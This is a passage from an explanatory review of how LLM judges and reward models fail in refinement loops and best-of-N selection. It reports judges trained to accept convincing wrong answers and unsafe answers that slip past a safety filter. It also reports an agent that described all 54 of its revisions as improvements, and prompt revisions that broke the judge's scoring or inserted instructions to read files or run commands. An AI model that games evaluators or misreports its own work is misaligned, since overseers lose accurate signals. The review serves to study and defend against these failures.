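| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

SLOP added between one and three points for the three weaker generators and nothing for the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini. A single answer from Phi was right more often than the other three generators' answers were, even with Phi's help, so Phi is more useful here as the generator. The experiment included no trained reward models. It supports calibrating weights on labelled examples, but it doesn't show how much that would help an ensemble of ordinary reward models, or whether weights fitted to first drafts would still suit revised ones.

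### Wrong answers that convince every judge

Judges from different companies seem like a natural way to get independent errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how well this works on wrong answers that had become convincing to one judge through training rather than a refinement loop. Qwen3 4B answered GSM8K questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and then trained on those verdicts. Its instructions suppressed written reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. Other judges, whose verdicts had never been used in the training, then scored the same answers.

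| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one of three training runs. Across all three, the strict panel of three families accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training. In the run shown, it accepted right answers only about nine percentage points more often than wrong ones, so unanimous approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

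Even if the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% of the wrong answers ($0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92$). Each judge accepted too many of these answers for unanimity to help much. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward raised the panel's acceptance rate for wrong answers to 73%. It also raised the rate for a fourth judge, which had no part in the training, from 56% to 85%.

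Zhou found a similar gap without any training when a judge chose among programs written by Qwen3 1.7B. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed hidden tests. With 16 programs per problem, the gap was 59 points, though the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

The danger depends heavily on how often the generator is wrong, because a judge can only wrongly accept answers that are wrong. When Qwen3 4B reasoned normally and got 84% of similar mathematics questions right, the gap after training was only nine points. A strong generator on easy tasks gives the judge far fewer wrong answers to accept than one working at the limit of its ability.

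### A judge that answers first

Zhou attributes the failure to *anchoring*, in which a judge that reads a plausible answer tends to assess whether it looks right instead of working out the right answer. When told to recompute the solution with the answer in view, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could still see the other answer throughout. This test used 128 questions, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

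If the judge works independently and accepts only an exact match, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. This gives an upper limit:

$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} \le 1-a$$

where $a$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions the generator got wrong. Those questions are probably harder than average, so the judge's overall accuracy may make the limit look safer than it is. In the programming test, answering first reduced an 8B judge's gap at 16 programs from 38 points to 23, but it increased the 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64 because that judge's own programs were mostly wrong.

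*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the remedy in a setting closer to refinement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight versions of a small Python function, and the two with the highest scores became the starting point for the next eight. Each run lasted 12 rounds and produced 96 programs. Half of each score came from tests that the search could use, and half came from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. The table covers two runs of each kind and counts the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a separate set of hidden tests that played no part in the search.

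| Task | Judge with its standard instructions | Judge that answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Parsing written durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

In the interval task, the typical faulty program merged the ranges 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch. The standard judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. The judge that solved the task itself before grading wrote a correct program, and the problem disappeared.

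In the duration task, the judge that answered first wrote an incorrect program that accepted badly formed input. With the standard judge, both runs recovered and ended with correct programs. With the judge that answered first, one run ended at 96% on the hidden tests. The other ended at 67%, exactly the score of the judge's own program, because the search had settled on the judge's mistake.

Gozel recommends asking the judge to solve a few tasks and checking its answers against hidden tests before relying on this method. The probe cost about 15 pence for Opus. Opus failed the duration task in all three attempts, which correctly indicated a problem there. But it also solved the interval task only once in three attempts, even though answering first worked perfectly on that task in both runs, so three attempts are too few to predict the result reliably. A larger judge isn't always safer. The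 smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and with the standard instructions it let through only four faulty programs out of 96.

The study covers only four tasks, two of which Sonnet solved from the start. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, and discloses this. Still, the two papers describe the same mechanism. Having the judge answer first helps when it can do the task, and it suits short answers or programs better than letters or essays, which have no single correct answer to compare against.

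### When one model filters and another ranks

Many systems use a safety model to reject some answers and then a reward model to rank the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how the errors of the two models can combine. The safety model lets a few unsafe answers through. If the reward model tends to give those answers its highest scores, drawing more answers makes it more likely that an unsafe one is selected.

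In the simulation, 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter rejects the other 60%. The reward model's errors are five times as large on the unsafe answers that pass as on the safe ones. The system returns an unsafe answer about 2% of the time with one draw and 99.96% of the time with 8,192 draws, although neither model has changed.

The effect was much milder with real models. Wachi and colleagues drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5 7B for each of 714 prompts that try to elicit harmful responses. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model ranked those that passed, and a separate classifier judged which were unsafe. With the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe answers returned rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. With Skywork-Reward-V2 and the same answers and filter, it fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

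At 256 draws, cases where only unsafe answers passed the filter accounted for 1.6 percentage points with either reward model. Almost all the rest of the difference came from prompts where a safe answer was available but an unsafe one scored higher. A reward model therefore needs a test on answers the filter accepts by mistake, which a general accuracy score doesn't provide.

The paper's remedy applies pessimistic selection to the answers that pass the filter, so that no answer becomes too dominant. Let $u$ be the unsafe share of the answers that pass. Let $C$ be the average factor by which the selection method raises the probability of the answers it returns, so that $C=1$ means choosing at random. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

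$$u+\sqrt{(C-1)\,u\,(1-u)}$$

This limit doesn't grow with the number of draws as long as $C$ stays bounded, but it can be loose. With $u=0.09$ and $C=2$, it is 38%. In practice, the remedy kept the Beaver results closer to random choice among the accepted answers, but with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, more than ordinary selection did. In this experiment, using a better reward model was more effective than the remedy.

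The same combination can occur with any filter, such as a fact-checker followed by a reward model for style. Wachi and colleagues' theory requires independent draws and doesn't cover refinement. They suspect that feedback from earlier scores would worsen the problem, but they didn't test this.

### Evidence the draft doesn't contain

Adding judges can't supply a fact that is missing from everything they read. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested this by keeping the agent and task the same and changing only the information used to decide whether to accept a revision. The agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. A simulation on a separate network, which the agent could not access, calculated how many of a fixed group of visitors would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps.

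In the first version, the loop accepted a revision based on the agent's own description of it. In the second, a stronger model judged the revision after reading the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. In the third, the loop accepted a revision only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each version ran three times, with six rounds per run, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

| Basis for accepting a revision | Accepted revisions that didn't help | Real improvements accepted | Final sign-ups |
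|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | 56% | 100% | 77 |
| A stronger model that reads the files | 44% | 63% | 87 |
| The simulated records | 0%, by definition | 100% | 113 |

The agent described all 54 of its revisions as improvements. The stronger model was more selective, but it still approved changes that followed common design advice but lowered sign-ups. One of these, a new banner and list of benefits, lowered them by 23. The model also rejected more than a third of the changes that worked.

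In a control experiment, the goal was a list of five requirements, such as an email field and a set number of words, that anyone could check by reading the files. The stronger model accepted no useless revisions on that task, while half of the revisions accepted based on the agent's own account of them were useless. The model had failed on sign-ups because the files don't show how visitors will react.

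Park and Choi also removed the numbers from the feedback, so the agent learned only whether the loop had accepted each change. Final sign-ups averaged 110 instead of 113. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting harmful revisions, though three runs are too few to rule out a modest effect of the numbers.

The records became the proxy score once the loop used them to accept revisions, so the 113 sign-ups are not a held-out result. One accepted change removed email verification, which raised the count but may have added sign-ups of little value. The stronger model had rejected that kind of change. The simulation also avoids the noise of real visitors. A real trial would need roughly 15,000 visitors for each version to distinguish a sign-up rate of 11% from one of 10%, far too many for most refinement loops to collect between rounds.

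The controlled experiment is a small pilot with one agent model and a simulator that Park and Choi designed. They also describe a real service where an agent loop approved all 57 cycles it evaluated over about six weeks, while sign-ups and other outside measures stayed flat. This experience report, which has no comparison group, shows that the failure occurs in practice but not how often.

### Checks that a judge can't overrule

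Outside evidence is easier to get from fixed rules than from real-world outcomes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes several months of running loops that revised prompts for contract review and code assessment. In an early version, one revision replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output no longer contained scores, so the software recorded every score as 3 out of 5. These default scores had an average error of 0.92 against the reference scores, compared with 0.96 for the original judge, so the loop kept the broken prompt.

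In the later design, simple program checks run first, and an approval from the LLM judge can't override them. The checks limit the size of each change, look for forbidden instructions and confirm that the result still has the required format. When a revision passes these checks and the judge approves it, the system reruns the whole test set and undoes the change if the pass rate has dropped.

Over roughly 50 rounds on ten test sets, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of them lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%, even though the judge had approved them. Three others contained instructions for the model to read files or run commands. One alarm came from a *canary*, a test case that can be passed only with access to stored answers.

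The report doesn't compare these loops with the same loops run without the checks, so we can't tell from the 13 interventions how much the checks improved quality. The test sets had only 9 to 100 cases, all the models came from one family, and an LLM judge decided whether some of the cases passed. Outside labels can also be wrong. A data-import error marked a faulty contract as compliant, and the loop then deleted correct tax rules to match the label.

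In a loop that revises answers, similar checks might confirm that a summary stays within its word limit, that its figures appear in the source and that its links work. If an evaluator fails to return a score, the loop should treat the draft as unscored rather than give it an average score.

### Practical rules and their evidence

- Run executable checks wherever they exist, and keep some of them out of the loop. The evidence here is the strongest, because Yang and colleagues' programming experiment and Park and Choi's control task both show large gains from checkable criteria. In Gozel's interval task, however, every faulty program passed all the tests that the search could use, and only the hidden tests exposed the fault.

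- Let a fresh evaluator choose the final answer, preferably one with a different base model and no access to the loop's history. It could compare the best draft from each round with the original. The support is indirect. Eisenstein and colleagues showed that reward models from other pretraining runs are less impressed by a reward model's favourite answers, and the essay experiment's offline judge stayed close to human ratings. Neither study tested a fresh evaluator as the final selector in a refinement loop, and Zhou's results show that it can accept the same wrong answers.

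- Add a different reward model before adding another copy of the same kind. Controlled experiments support this for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, mostly with small models from 2023. A judge that answers first is worth trying on tasks with short, checkable answers, after a test of whether it can solve them, but the evidence comes from two small studies.

- Have people check some of the highest-scoring answers, mixed with random first drafts and without the scores. Overrated answers collect at the top, so a sample of all answers would catch fewer of them. This follows from how selection works, and none of these studies measured how much harm such checks prevent. If one top answer in ten is bad, 30 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. If one in fifty is bad, the chance is only 45%, so a clean sample of 30 is not enough for a task where rare failures are costly.
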